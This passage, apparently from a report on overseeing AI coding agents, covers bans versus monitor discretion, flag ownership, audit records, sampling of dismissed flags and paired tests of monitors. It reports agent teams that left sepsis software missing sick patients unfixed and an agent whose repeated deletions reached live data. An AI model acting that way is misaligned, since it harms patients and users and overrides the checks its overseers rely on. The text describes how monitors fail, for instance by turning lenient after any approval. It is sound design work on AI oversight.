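Whether to ban an action outright or leave it to the monitor's discretion depends mainly on how often the action is legitimate and how bad the worst case is. Fixed bans suit the few actions that agents rarely need and nobody can undo, while discretion suits the many more that are usually harmless and can do only limited damage. Anthropic's Claude Code combines the two by applying a company's fixed rules before the classifier evaluates an action. Even where the monitor has discretion, the organization can set how long a case may wait and what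 happens when that time runs out.

### Who is responsible for the flag?

When a flag goes to several reviewers, each may assume that someone else will deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in teams of AI agents. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The agents could not meet both their goal for catching cases and their goal for limiting costs.

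Software built by teams of agents generally caught fewer sepsis cases than software built by a single agent. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the gap was 59 percentage points. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, and when they saw that it would miss sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety. Making one agent the safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked well with three of the five models and unevenly with the other two. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification worked most reliably. Results were less clear on a second task, building a news recommender, where the gaps were smaller and the agents' failure to take responsibility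 explained less.

All the models were Claude models, and none of the tasks involved monitoring. The safety score also rewarded software for treating more patients regardless of cost, so a safety lead for a monitor might likewise cause more needless stops. Still, the result fits what happened at OpenAI, where several teams each saw part of the problem. It is sensible to give each flag one named owner who can read the relevant records, can pause the agent, and must close the case.

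### Checking the decisions afterward

AARM requires a signed record of every decision, including the action, the context at the time, the rule that applied, the reason and the name of anyone who approved it. If the software deferred the action, a second record shows how the deferral ended. A company could also add a condition for reopening the case. If reviewers had closed the flags on the agent's six earlier deletions with the note "reopen if the demo's data source changes", the switch to live data would have alerted someone before the seventh deletion.

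Rechecking dismissed flags can reveal mistakes that no individual record shows. In the earlier example, the context check cleared about 1,803 flags, of which roughly five mattered. A random sample of 300 would cost $15,000 to review and have about a 60% chance of including at least one of the five. If the sample included none, the cleared flags could still contain as many as 16 serious cases.

Sampling more heavily where the possible loss is large would work better. Suppose 200 of the cleared flags involve live data and include four of the five serious cases. Reviewing all 200 would cost $10,000 and could find all four. A small random sample of the rest would show whether the company had overlooked another kind of serious case. The second reviewer should not see the original verdict, which could influence their own.

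Paired cases can test whether the monitor used the context it looked up, which neither records nor samples show. The two cases in a pair share a transcript and differ in one fact, such as whether the configuration shows a test database or a live one. The monitor passes a pair only if it gets both cases right. A monitor that flags everything would get half of the cases right but pass none of the pairs, while one that guesses at random would pass a quarter of the pairs.

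The test should also include a version with the record missing, where the monitor should look further or ask. Another version should change an irrelevant fact, such as by adding a ticket for a different table, and the verdict should stay the same. That version would catch a monitor that becomes more lenient whenever it finds an approval of any kind.

Yang and colleagues used pairs of this kind for payments, and Jing and colleagues varied the permission records for the same operation. Neither experiment tested whether a monitor could judge how much a deviation mattered. A company could build such a test from flags it has already closed. It would keep each transcript, change one record and ask the system's owner what the right response would have been. Experts often disagree about severity, so two owners should answer separately, and the test should keep only the pairs on which they agree.
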